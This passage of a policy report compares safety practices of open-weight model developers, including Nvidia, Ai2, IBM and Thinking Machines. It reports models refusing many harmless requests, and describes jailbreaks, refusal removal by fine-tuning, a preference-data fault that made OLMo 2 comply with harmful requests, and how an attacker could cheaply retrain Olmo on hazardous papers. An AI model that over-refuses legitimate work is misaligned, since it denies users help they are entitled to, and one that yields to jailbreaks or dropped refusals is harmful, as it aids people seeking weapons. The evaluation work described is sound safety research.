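Ultra is hard to classify under the framework, which puts frontier models in MR5 but defines them as models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Ultra doesn't meet that definition because it trailed two Chinese open-weight models on the day it came out, although Nvidia (2026) calls it "frontier-scale" in the model card. The table, however, supports putting Ultra in MR5, because Nvidia promotes it as a general-purpose model for long-running autonomous tasks, which fits two of the three criteria. A team that thought of Ultra as a text generator could argue for a much lower class.

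Depending on a model's class, its release can be stopped by a committee outside the product team, by an executive who probably wants the product released, or by nobody above the engineers. The Ultra report doesn't give the model's class in its account of training and evaluation. In August 2025, when the framework took effect, Nvidia stated that it had no frontier models in development.

The definition also has a more general weakness, which is that a model that only equals the best in the world does not count as a frontier model, however dangerous the best models have become. Meta and Google also decide how much to test partly by comparing a model with a stronger one, but they compare it with their own models, while Nvidia compares it with every developer's.

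For the detailed assessment, Nvidia scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms is 0.5, 1 or 2. Higher numbers are worse, so a hazard that is hard to detect scores higher than an obvious one. The formula has no term for how many people get hurt. It also caps very unlikely hazards at 16, even if they are permanent, instantaneous, hidden and random. A chatbot fault that happens often, comes and goes, and is somewhat hard to spot can score 36. This may be a workable way for a company with thousands of products to rank ordinary defects, but it would rank a small chance of a pandemic below a common nuisance.

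In Nvidia's worked example, the risk score for a model that can spread disinformation falls from 49 to 5 after Nvidia blocks toxic prompts, limits how fast people can use the model and adds a hidden watermark to its output. (The published scale cannot produce a 49; the nearest possible score is 48.) Someone who downloads the open weights can avoid all three safeguards, so the risk in that case is still close to its original level.

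Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer has fewer ways to reduce risk once a model can be downloaded. Still, many of the measures they list, such as checking customers' identities, rolling a model back or withdrawing it from the market, depend on Nvidia controlling the copy. They also promise to restrict fine-tuning of frontier models in Nvidia's own service, NeMo Customizer, but a user with the weights can fine-tune a model without it.

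METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Nvidia's framework among twelve published frontier safety policies and includes capability thresholds among the common elements. Nvidia's framework covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it sets no threshold for any of them and specifies no test score that would stop a release. It recommends WMDP, the public set of questions on hazardous knowledge that Meta used on Muse Glimmer. Nvidia could easily have run WMDP on Ultra, which would have allowed a direct comparison with Meta's figures.

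Simkin and colleagues add that Nvidia stores the relevant data from its risk evaluations in its model cards. If Nvidia does this consistently, a Nemotron card should include the model's class, its hazard scores and the tests behind them.

### What outsiders can check in the data

Simkin and colleagues also state that Nvidia filters its training data to remove examples that could give a model abilities likely to increase misuse. Their only example is known images of child sexual abuse. In the Ultra report, Nvidia describes filtering the new pre-training data for quality, format and duplicates, but doesn't mention removing hazardous biology or chemistry. The data includes academic texts, and Nvidia trained Ultra further on chemistry and biology after pre-training.

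Unlike most developers, Nvidia has published enough for outsiders to check for themselves. A biosecurity researcher could search the released text for papers on making viruses more transmissible and count the results to find out whether a filter had removed such material.

An experiment would be more informative than a search, and Nvidia's work on legal data offers a template. Nvidia took a partly trained version of Nano and trained it on another 100 billion tokens that included the new legal texts. Its average score on a legal benchmark rose from 64.6 to 74.7. A researcher could run a similar experiment in biology by training one copy with the hazardous papers and another without them, then asking both the same questions. OpenAI and Google have not published such a comparison between filtered and unfiltered models.

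The check is limited because Nvidia has released much of the data but not all of it. Ultra trained on 20 trillion tokens, and Nvidia promised to release more than 10 trillion for the whole family, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because training can repeat the same text. Some of the post-training data came from an internal proprietary set. A search of the public data could prove that dangerous papers got through, but it couldn't rule out their presence in the unreleased data. The non-profit Ai2 releases its data more fully, which makes its OLMo models better subjects for this kind of audit.

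In their 2026 tests, Nvidia's partners Scale AI and Alice examined how the models behave but did not audit the published training data.

### Tests by Nvidia's partners

The most useful published refusal figures come from Scale AI, a data company that tested and retrained two Nemotron 3.5 models. Its *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives results for the 30-billion-parameter Lightning model on FORTRESS. This is Scale's own benchmark of 500 dangerous requests and 500 similar-looking harmless ones, and lower scores are better.

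| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Before Scale's training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score, with step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Risk score, without it | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Refusals of harmless requests, with reasoning | 8.0% | 12.5% |

Turning off reasoning, which any user can do, more than doubled the original model's risk score. Even after Scale's training, the model did worse without reasoning than the original had done with it. Ultra also has a reasoning-off mode, so a single refusal rate for it could have been quite misleading, had Nvidia published one.

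Scale also tested the larger Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on requests to sort people by guessed traits such as religion or national origin. Bolt declined 8% of these requests as Nvidia released it. After further training, it declined 59% and still completed nearly all the lawful versions of the same tasks. This training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186. It is encouraging that a business can fix a weakness so cheaply, but the low price also suggests that training a model to refuse less often might cost little too. OpenAI had already shown with gpt-oss that training can bring refusals close to zero.

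Scale is not a neutral tester, because it works with Nvidia and sells the kind of training whose benefits it was measuring. A poor starting score helps its case. The security company Alice has a similar interest, since it sells data for such training. Its press release, *Alice Collaborates with Inflection AI and AI21*, published by Business News This Week, claims that further training made Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 41 points more resistant to prompt injection. If that is right, Nvidia's own training had left a large gap. Neither company's announced results cover Ultra.

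### Filters and scanners

Nvidia also gives developers tools to test and protect models themselves. One is garak, a public scanner that automatically tries known attacks on a model and reports which ones work. Simkin and colleagues describe it as a top-priority check before Nvidia releases a model. The main evaluation doesn't include garak results, but anyone can run the scanner on Ultra, which partly makes up for their absence.

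NeMo Guardrails, another free tool, can check a user's message, the documents an agent retrieves, the actions it takes and the answer it gives. It can work with filter models, including Nvidia's own. Nvidia says one of these, the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Content Safety, is about 84% accurate on multilingual tests.

A filter with that figure can still block more harmless messages than harmful ones. Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and the filter is wrong 16% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 84 of the harmful messages but also block 1,584 harmless ones. The company would have to adjust the filter's sensitivity or have people review what it blocks.

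### Why a chip maker gives models away

Nvidia argues that openness benefits customers because they can evaluate the data and weights before using a model. In *What are the benefits and downsides of open models* (2026), the company emphasises control, transparency and customisation, but concedes that customers give up the convenience of a service that the vendor runs and updates.

HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Open Models To Power High-Efficiency Agentic AI* describes the free models as a bet on demand for the hardware and software they run on. Nvidia gains when a bank runs Nemotron on Nvidia chips, and it gains nearly as much when the bank runs Kimi K3 on them. This helps explain why Nvidia can share its data and recipes so freely. OpenAI would help its competitors by publishing the same things, whereas Nvidia mostly helps its customers.

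It also gives Nvidia less reason than most companies to hold a model back. Keeping the weights private would not protect a subscription business, and every capable open model creates demand for chips. A serious attack using Nemotron would damage Nvidia's reputation and might lead to new laws against open weights, but those harms are distant and uncertain compared with immediate sales.

Nvidia's choice of which dangers to work on reflects this incentive. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes guidance that Nvidia published with Microsoft in October 2026 on the risks businesses take on when they use open-weight models, and a set of tests called Model Risk Bench that Nvidia released with other partners. Scale's work under that guidance covers dangerous requests, but also unlawful profiling, instructions that waste a customer's tokens, and users who trust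 the model too much. Together with Ultra's training against hijacked agents, this is serious work on what could go wrong for the company that deploys Nemotron. People outside that company also need to know what the model could do for someone who downloads it to hurt them. Customers are unlikely to ask Nvidia to test for this, so Nvidia would have to decide on its own to publish such a test.

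## Ai2's OLMo models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a non-profit that discloses more about how it makes its language models than OpenAI, Meta, Google or Nvidia does. With its OLMo models, it publishes the training data, the code and many intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. In its safety results, Ai2 discloses much less about what an attacker could do with the models.

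### What Ai2 publishes

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes OLMo 2, which Ai2 released in sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, along with the datasets, checkpoints, logs, and training and evaluation code. Olmo 3 (Ai2 changed the spelling) followed on 20 November 2025 in sizes of 7 and 32 billion. Its main versions are Base, the model before assistant training; Think, which reasons step by step; and Instruct, which answers directly. On 12 December Ai2 added improved 32-billion-parameter models called Olmo 3.1.

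Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) argue in *Olmo 3* that developers should release the whole "model flow", which includes every stage, checkpoint and dataset behind a model. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens chosen from a pool of 9 trillion, and it released both the pool and the selection. Anyone can therefore check whether a particular virology paper was in the training data. This isn't possible with Nvidia's models, because Nvidia released only part of its data and a search of that part can't rule a paper out.

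Ai2 also offers a tool that traces a model's output back to training text. The launch announcement, *Olmo 3*, presents tracing as a way to connect the model's intermediate reasoning with the data behind it. A match shows that similar text was in the training data, but not that this text caused the answer. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model, which they can do with Olmo because the code and checkpoints are public.

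The later releases are mostly for research. In October 2026 Ai2 presented work on Olmo Hybrid and Bolmo, and in November it released Olmicro, five base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes them as a low-compute way to study how language models learn.

### What Ai2 removed from the data

Most of Olmo 3's pre-training data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents and used a blocklist to remove spam and adult sites. It then discarded pages that were repetitive, badly formed or not in English, and removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion documents.

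Ai2 checked its collection of academic PDFs more carefully for personal data. It used one Google Gemma model to scan the first page of each document for sensitive details, such as government identity numbers or medical information about a named person, and a smaller Gemma model to classify the type of document. Ai2 then applied rules based on whether people normally publish that type of document. For example, a conference paper with its author's name and employer could stay, but a bank statement with the same details could not. This step removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

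In their main account of how they prepared the web pages and PDFs, Ettinger and colleagues describe no filter for toxic language beyond the list of adult sites, and none for hazardous biology or chemistry. Ai2 increased the share of science in the training data. Academic PDFs supply 13.6% of the pre-training tokens, and Ai2 chose a mix of web pages that strongly favours science and technology because small test models did better with it. This is sensible for a model intended for researchers, but it makes a filter for hazardous science more relevant.

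### Safety training and refusal scores

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 to refuse harmful requests during post-training. Safety prompts made up about 4% of the examples in the first stage for the 7-billion-parameter Think model and about 5% for the Instruct models. They made up about 10% of the prompts in the Instruct models' preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The prompts came from three public collections, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. For the Think models, Ai2 used the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to write the reasoning and answers.

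Ettinger and colleagues report safety scores after each stage of post-training, which is unusually informative. Their average covers six tests of how a model responds to harmful requests, including jailbreaks, and also penalises refusals of harmless requests. The table shows this average and some separate results for the larger Think models and their peers. The last column is the percentage of correct answers on WMDP, the public test of hazardous knowledge that Meta also used. Ettinger and colleagues report the error rate instead.

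| Model | Safety average | "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks resisted | Harmful WildJailbreak prompts refused | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | WMDP correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 68.8 | 20.2% | 25.6% | 99.7% | 65.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 83.6 | 54.7% | 71.7% | 92.3% | 67.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.0 | 59.0% | 12.6% | 100.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | 82.7 | 88.7% | 47.0% | 94.0% | 69.0% |
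| K2-V2 Instruct 70B | 88.5 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 5.7% | 64.4% |

K2-V2, from the open-model project LLM360, has the best average, partly because it refused almost everything that resembled an attack. It answered only 5.7% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. A business that chose a model by the average alone would get one that refused many legitimate customer requests.

The November version of Olmo 3 Think resisted only a fifth of the "Do Anything Now" prompts, a well-known family of jailbreaks that tell a model to ignore its rules. After another 21 days of reinforcement learning, Olmo 3.1 did far better. Ettinger and colleagues don't discuss this improvement when they introduce the new version. They say that most benchmarks outside mathematics, reasoning and instruction following were largely unchanged, apart from a drop on a chat test, but their results table shows that the safety average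 rose by almost 15 points.

The Instruct models did better. Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B averaged 89.5, ahead of all seven models in its comparison, including Gemma 3 27B at 68.8. But Ai2 had an advantage on these six tests, because it used them during development and two came from the same projects as its safety training data. Ai2 held back StrongReject, a test of harmful requests, until the end, so its results are better evidence. On StrongReject, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model led Qwen 3 8B by 4.6 points, half its 9.2-point lead on the six-test average.

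### The test of hazardous knowledge

WMDP is the only one of Ai2's ten listed safety tests that measures hazardous knowledge, so Ai2 reported a dangerous-capability evaluation, but a limited one. Ai2 compared the results with those of similarly sized models and gave no scores for human experts or novices. The evaluation also doesn't distinguish between a model that lacks the knowledge and one that refuses to answer.

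Between the first stage of post-training and the final Olmo 3.1 Think model that Ai2 released, refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts rose from 17.6% to 71.7%. Correct answers on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, also rose, from 59.8% to 67.3%.

Ettinger and colleagues say they chose WMDP and the other three held-out tests because recent safety evaluations often use them. Their list doesn't include hacking exercises, laboratory troubleshooting or a repeat of WMDP after adversarial fine-tuning. They don't say there whether they considered such tests unnecessary for models of this size.

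Ai2 could have made a reasonable marginal-risk argument from its own results. Qwen 3 32B was already available, was about the same size and answered 76.0% of the WMDP questions correctly, almost nine points more than Olmo 3.1 Think. This comparison uses a named baseline tested under the same conditions, which is more than Google offered for Gemma 3, but it covers only knowledge. Ai2 also trained the Instruct models to search scientific literature. On LitQA2, a set of questions about research papers, Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B scored 55.6% with search tools, against 46.7% for the best of three Qwen models. Ai2 reasonably reports this as a measure of usefulness, but OpenAI had found that browsing raised scores on biological-risk tests, so it would have been worthwhile for Ai2 to test hazardous questions with the same search tools.

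### Why open data can't replace a test

A complete list of a model's training data does not show what the model learned. A paper on making a toxin may have had no effect on the model, or the model may be able to work out a missing step from ordinary chemistry that no sensible filter would remove. Nobody can read 5.9 trillion tokens and judge, so the practical way to find out is to test the model with hard questions.

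If a model's training data is closed, outsiders can't tell whether a high score on a set of laboratory questions reflects understanding of the subject or answers seen in training. OpenAI dealt with this by writing new questions for gpt-oss. Olmo's training data is open, so researchers can search it for existing test questions.

Ai2's openness is less useful than OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning for deciding whether to release a model, but more useful for finding out afterwards why a model misbehaves. A developer could do both, and the combined results would be more convincing.

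### A fault in the preference data

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao of the California Institute of Technology and Santiago Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire used OLMo 2's public checkpoints to find a safety fault. The finished 7-billion-parameter model complied with harmful requests about 7% of the time when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, and almost never otherwise. Ordinary safety tests miss this because they pose the harmful request on its own.

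The checkpoint from before preference training almost never complied in either case, so the fault must have come from preference training. Ai2 had used 378,341 preference pairs. For each prompt, it collected answers from a pool of 20 models and had GPT-4o grade them. Ai2 used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the others. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it, so training on them rewarded compliance.

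To find the pairs responsible, the researchers compared the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. They took the average activations for a complying answer and subtracted those for a refusal, which gave a direction, *b*, for the change in behaviour. They did the same for the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, which gave a direction *d*. They then ranked the pairs by cosine similarity:

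score = (*b* · *d*) / (‖*b*‖ ‖*d*‖)

A score near 1 means training on the pair pushes the model toward the fault, and a negative score means it pushes the model away from it. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing.

Xiao and Aranguri then tested the ranking by repeating the preference training with changed data. When they removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, the rate of harmful answers fell by 63%, to 2.9%. When they kept those pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers, it fell by 78%, to 1.7%. This is strong evidence that the data caused much of the problem. They chose OLMo because the experiment needed the post-training data, the training software and the intermediate checkpoints, and they knew of no other recent, competitive model family that came with all three.

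Goodfire later found the same kind of mislabelled example in Olmo 3's preference data. Ai2 (2026) reports that preference training improved the model's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, for example when a user presented them as fiction. Goodfire could predict most such changes in behaviour from the data before training began. It also found that the data made Olmo more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change developers would be unlikely to test for.

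Both studies concern refusals, and neither shows how much Olmo could help someone make a weapon. Both also came after the release, with Xiao and Aranguri publishing more than a year after the OLMo 2 report. Goodfire develops these methods commercially, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Still, no outsider could have traced the fault to its source with the weights alone. Other safety research depends on the same access. In Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo*, a researcher who studies how to remove particular knowledge from trained models says this work needs models like Olmo.

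### What the same openness gives an attacker

Like Google and Nvidia, Ai2 publishes base models that have not had safety post-training. It also publishes RL-Zero, a set of models that it trained directly from the base model for tasks such as mathematics and coding, skipping the stage that contains most of the safety examples. These releases save an attacker little work, since refusals are already easy to remove.

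Ai2's training recipe could matter more. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the computing for Olmo 3 32B would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, but an attacker could start from a late checkpoint instead of training from scratch. After the main pre-training, Ai2 trained the model on another 100 billion tokens to strengthen particular abilities. One run of that stage used 512 chips for about a day and a half, which would cost less than $40,000 at the same rate. An attacker could repeat the stage with hazardous papers added, using Ai2's data to preserve the model's general skills. Defenders could also run the same experiment with those papers removed.

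For now, defenders probably gain more than attackers from Ai2 publishing everything. An attacker with $40,000 and the necessary expertise would do better to fine-tune a stronger model, and several were available by 2026. Researchers who want to study where a behaviour comes from have few alternatives to Olmo. This depends on Olmo staying well behind the best open-weight models, so it could change if Ai2 had the money to train a much more capable model. Ai2 would then need capability tests to know whether it should still publish everything.

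### Olmo 3 on the five questions

1. Ai2 tested Olmo 3 for hazardous knowledge with WMDP and compared it with similar models, but not with people. Its listed safety tests include none for hacking or practical laboratory skill.
2. The same list includes no test after adversarial fine-tuning.
3. Ai2 filtered out adult sites and some personal data. Its main account of the data describes no filter for hazardous science, but outsiders can check because the data is public.
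4. Ai2 encourages users to modify the model from any stage of training. Its safety scores describe its own versions, and it presents them without any claim that the refusals would survive further training.
5. Ai2 ran the reported safety tests itself and linked the technical report from the launch announcement. Goodfire's examination of the preference data came later.

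## IBM Granite and Microsoft Phi as models for business customers

IBM makes its open-weight Granite models for companies that want to run AI on their own systems, and it writes about safety mainly for the people who approve such purchases. It offers them an audited development process, signed model files, legally cleared training data and protection against copyright lawsuits. A bank or hospital has good reasons to want these assurances, but they don't show whether Granite could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and the model cards for Granite 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 list no test for that.

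IBM released Granite 4.0 on 2 October 2025 in sizes from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Granite 4.1 followed on 29 April 2026 and Granite 4.2 on 25 August, each in sizes of 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters. The 4.2 models reason step by step before they answer. In December they were still the newest language family on IBM's Hugging Face page, *Granite 4.2 Language Models*. Microsoft's Phi models, such as the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, are also small and compete for many of the same customers.

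### What the certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, data practices and safeguards. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the audit firm Schellman examined the AI management system behind the Granite language models in under three months and found no non-conformities, or places where it fell short of the standard.

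The certificate shows a buyer that IBM has written procedures and that an outsider has checked them. It is not a test of any model. If IBM's staff were to decide that an 8-billion-parameter model was too weak to need a biological-weapons test, record the reason and have the right manager sign it, that could be good practice under a management standard even if the decision was wrong.

IBM's marketing blurs the difference between certifying a management system and certifying the models developed under it. Soule and Bergmann's *IBM Granite 4.0* calls the new models the "world's first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification", though Schellman certified the management system. IBM obtained the certificate shortly before it released Granite 4.0. Almost a year later, IBM's documentation page *Granite 4.2* listed ISO certification among the features of Granite 4.2. The listing is legitimate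 because the certificate covers how IBM develops its models, but that also means a buyer can't use the certificate to judge how Granite 4.2 behaves.

Soule and Bergmann also tell organisations that they can build on Granite 4.0 with confidence even in "high-stakes contexts". Buyers should give more weight to the model card, IBM's *granite-4.0-h-small*, which warns that the model may give inaccurate, biased or unsafe answers and urges users to do their own safety testing.

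### Signed files

IBM cryptographically signs the files of its Granite 4 models before release. A customer who downloads a model can run a free program that checks the signature against IBM's identity, and the check fails if anyone has added, removed or changed a file. Signing protects customers from doctored copies of the open weights. For example, a criminal could upload a version of Granite that writes insecure code in certain situations. IBM's trust page, *Granite trust, safety and security*, still describes signing as an experimental feature.

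A valid signature proves that a Granite file came from IBM unaltered. It doesn't prove that the original model was safe, and it doesn't prevent people from altering their own copies. If someone trains Granite to stop refusing harmful requests, the altered model will fail the signature check, but that person has no reason to run the check. A company that fine-tunes Granite on its own documents also produces a model that doesn't match IBM's signature, so it has to keep track of that version itself.

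### Training data and the lawyers

Soule and Bergmann describe Granite 4.0's training data as "ethically acquired and enterprise-cleared". IBM trained the models on samples from a 22-trillion-token collection, and Soule and Bergmann name several of its sources, including Wikipedia and the web collections DataComp-LM and GneissWeb. Gauthier and Leist add that IBM tracks the origin and licence of more than 2.7 petabytes of training data. IBM's web crawler also follows website owners' instructions for crawlers.

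IBM published machine-readable files describing Granite 4.1 and its data, according to the Japanese version of its trust page, *Graniteの信頼、安全、そしてセキュリティー*. A customer's software can read these files and adjust its risk controls automatically.

Outsiders can check only part of IBM's claim that Granite's training data is "cleared". The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, found that IBM trained Granite 4.0 on a mix of available and internal datasets. The index found no training code. The claim also rests on IBM's own legal judgement. A web collection can have a permissive licence while the people who wrote the pages in it keep their copyright.

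IBM promises to indemnify customers, without a cap, against third-party intellectual-property claims over content that Granite generates. According to Soule and Bergmann, this promise covers only Granite models used on watsonx.ai, IBM's own platform. A bank that downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers gets the control and privacy that make open weights attractive, but the indemnity does not cover it.

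Legal clearance also has little to do with hazardous knowledge, since a paper on making a toxin more stable can be validly licensed. IBM doesn't mention removing hazardous biology or chemistry from the training data in the Granite 4.0 launch article or in the cards for the three generations. It may have removed such material without saying so, and because it already records the source and licence of each dataset, it would be well placed to label hazardous material in the same records.

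### Refusal scores up to Granite 4.1

IBM's safety results for Granite 4.0 and 4.1 come from tests of how the models respond to harmful requests. The figures below are from IBM's model cards for Granite 4.0, 4.1 (*granite-4.1-8b*) and 4.2 (*Granite-4.2-8B*, 2026). Each card covers several model sizes.

| Model | SALAD-Bench | AttaQ | Tulu 3 safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Micro, 3B | 97.1 | 86.1 | Not listed |
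| Granite 4.0 H-Small, 32B | 97.3 | 86.6 | Not listed |
| Granite 4.1, 3B | 94.0 | 81.9 | 66.8 |
| Granite 4.1, 8B | 95.8 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Granite 4.1, 30B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 78.2 |
| Granite 4.2, all sizes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Safety scores depend heavily on the choice of test. The smallest Granite 4.1 model had a near-perfect score on SALAD-Bench but scored 66.8 on the Tulu 3 tests, which come from an earlier Ai2 project. IBM deserves credit for adding a harder test that made its models look worse. It also published scores showing that the 3-billion-parameter model did three to four points worse on the two older tests than the Granite 4.0 version.

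The Granite model cards don't explain what the SALAD-Bench and AttaQ scores count, and they compare Granite only with other Granite models. IBM claims on its trust page that Granite outperforms similar models on the main safety benchmarks, but the cards don't contain the figures a buyer would need to check that.

Five days after releasing Granite 4.0, IBM changed the model's chat format to include a default instruction to give "professional, accurate, and safe" answers. Copies downloaded before then lack the instruction, and anyone with the weights can delete it. It is also missing from the model card's example of the model using outside tools, which has a different default message. The card doesn't make clear whether IBM measured the safety scores with or without the instruction.

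The Granite 4.2 card has results on twenty benchmarks, none of which tests safety. IBM says it tuned the model for safety in a final phase of reinforcement learning, so it very likely measured the effect. The omission matters more than it would have for the earlier models because Granite 4.2 can answer with full reasoning, brief reasoning or none. Scale AI found that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning became far more likely to give dangerous answers with its reasoning turned off. A careful buyer would therefore want refusal scores for each mode. The card has none, although IBM advertises the 4.2 family as coming with "full transparency disclosures".

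### The filter and the bug bounty

IBM recommends running Granite 4.1 and 4.2 with Granite Guardian, its family of filter models. The filters' risk categories draw on the AI Risk Atlas, IBM's catalogue of AI risks (*Granite Guardian*, 2024). The filters check for harmful content, bias, jailbreak attempts, invented facts, and answers that don't match the documents a company has supplied. They also work with other developers' models.

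The latest version of Guardian, 4.1, improved most at quality control, according to scores listed by Ollama (2026), which distributes models for people to run on their own computers. In tests of judging whether an answer follows several instructions at once, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on good and bad answers) rose from 0.458 for version 3.3 to 0.844 for 4.1. The F1 score for recognising unsafe content unlike the filter's training examples fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.79, so a customer who upgrades only for safety may gain nothing.

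IBM also pays outside researchers to attack Granite in business-like settings with the Guardian filter switched on. This is the right test for a company that plans to use both, and it is harder for the researchers, who must get past the filter as well as the model's refusals. IBM invited selected researchers through the security company HackerOne to look for jailbreaks and other flaws, with up to $100,000 available in rewards, and later renewed the programme.

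IBM's bounty programme tests Granite with Guardian running, so it is a poor test of deliberate misuse, since anyone who downloads Granite can leave Guardian out. A bounty for that kind of misuse would let researchers fine-tune Granite without Guardian and pay them for getting dangerous help that other available models don't provide. IBM uses the existing programme's findings to generate training data for future versions, which customers must install to benefit.

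Microsoft used a similar loop for its Phi models and called it a "break-fix" cycle when describing the Phi-3 generation. It trained the model on safety examples, ran benchmarks, had a red team attack the result and used the failures to choose examples for the next round. Repeating the cycle is better than testing once at the end because fixing one weakness can expose or create another. The cycle improves the released model's behaviour but doesn't measure its underlying ability.

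### Buyer risk and public risk

If a retailer uses Granite to write advertisements and one closely copies a photographer's published text, the photographer could sue the retailer. IBM addresses this risk with its licence records and, on watsonx.ai, its indemnity. If Granite gives a customer an insulting or invented answer, Guardian may detect it. The retailer's main protection against leaks of confidential data is being able to run the model on its own machines. The model cards have no separate score for privacy or for bias.

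Someone could download the same model, remove its refusals and use it to plan a poisoning. The victims would have no contract with IBM. The person would not have to run Guardian, and neither the model's signature nor IBM's copyright protections would prevent the misuse. The harm would depend on how much the model could help, but the model cards list no dangerous-capability evaluations or adversarial fine-tuning.

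IBM's emphasis reflects what its customers ask for. Kate Soule, who directs technical product management for Granite, says in IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* that she hopes certification will let companies trust an open model as they trust IBM's other products. *IBM's Granite 4.1* quotes a prediction that developers who release weights without certification and indemnity will lose corporate customers to those who provide them. Corporate buyers are unlikely to reject Granite over the lack of a published virology score. IBM can therefore win business by documenting its models thoroughly, yet have no commercial reason to test them for risks to the public.

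### Whether small size justifies the omission

The best defence of IBM is that Granite is too weak to matter to a serious attacker. The 30-billion-parameter Granite 4.2 scores 66.4% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, while Google's Gemma 4 31B, a model of similar size that was already available, scores 84.3%. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, Granite scores 29.2 and Kimi K3 scores 88.3. An attacker who can choose any open-weight model has little reason to pick Granite. This marginal-risk argument is reasonable, and it implies that fully repeating OpenAI's work on gpt-oss would be excessive.

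The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a model can do. The 8-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 scored 42.0% on GPQA in April, and Granite 4.2, at the same size, scored 64.1% in August. IBM made both from the same base model, Granite-4.1-8B-Base, so the gain came from further training and from letting the model reason before it answers. Even if an 8-billion-parameter model was too weak to need testing in April, that may no longer have been true by August.

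Soule and Bergmann also list cybersecurity among the subjects that IBM covered in Granite 4.0's post-training. That training could have made the models better at hacking than their general scores suggest, or it could have taught them mostly defensive work. Testing the models on a few capture-the-flag exercises would help show which.

Small models are also cheap to test. Ai2 ran the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge on Olmo models almost the same size as Granite models. IBM could run it on Granite with the refusals removed and report the score alongside Gemma's. If Granite is as harmless as its size suggests, publishing the result would do IBM little harm and would give the public the kind of evidence IBM's customers already get about copyright.

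## Venture-backed startups

In 2026 two startups, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, released open-weight models many times larger than IBM's Granite. Both companies tested for dangerous capabilities and concluded that their models added little risk beyond that of models people could already download. Arcee AI, a smaller startup, released a 400-billion-parameter model early that year and lists no safety tests among its evaluations.

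### Inkling

Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, had roughly 200 employees when it launched Inkling on 15 July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and accepts text, images and audio. The company expects to earn its revenue from Tinker, a service customers use to fine-tune models, so its business depends on people modifying Inkling.

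Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports safety figures only for how models respond to harmful requests and to harmless requests that resemble them. The most useful figures come from FORTRESS, the Scale AI benchmark that Scale also used to test Nemotron. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Model | FORTRESS, dangerous requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
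| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% |

Inkling scored best on dangerous requests among the six open models in the card. The card also gives a refusal score for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a score Nvidia left out of its own main results. On the other safety test, StrongREJECT, all nine models scored between 98.0% and 99.8%, too close together to separate the models.

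Thinking Machines also tested Inkling for dangerous capabilities in CBRN subjects, hacking, and the strategic deception and sabotage that could lead to loss of control, but it gives no scores. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the methods more fully, also without scores. The company wrote this account after releasing a second model, Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) dates that release to 30 July, so the fuller account came at least two weeks after the Inkling weights.

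Thinking Machines Lab carried out adversarial fine-tuning by training versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. It ran these versions on its CBRN and hacking tests and found them comparable to existing open-weight models. This corresponds to the first stage of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. Thinking Machines Lab doesn't describe an equivalent of OpenAI's second stage, which was further training in biology and hacking, so its test estimates what a less ambitious attacker could do.

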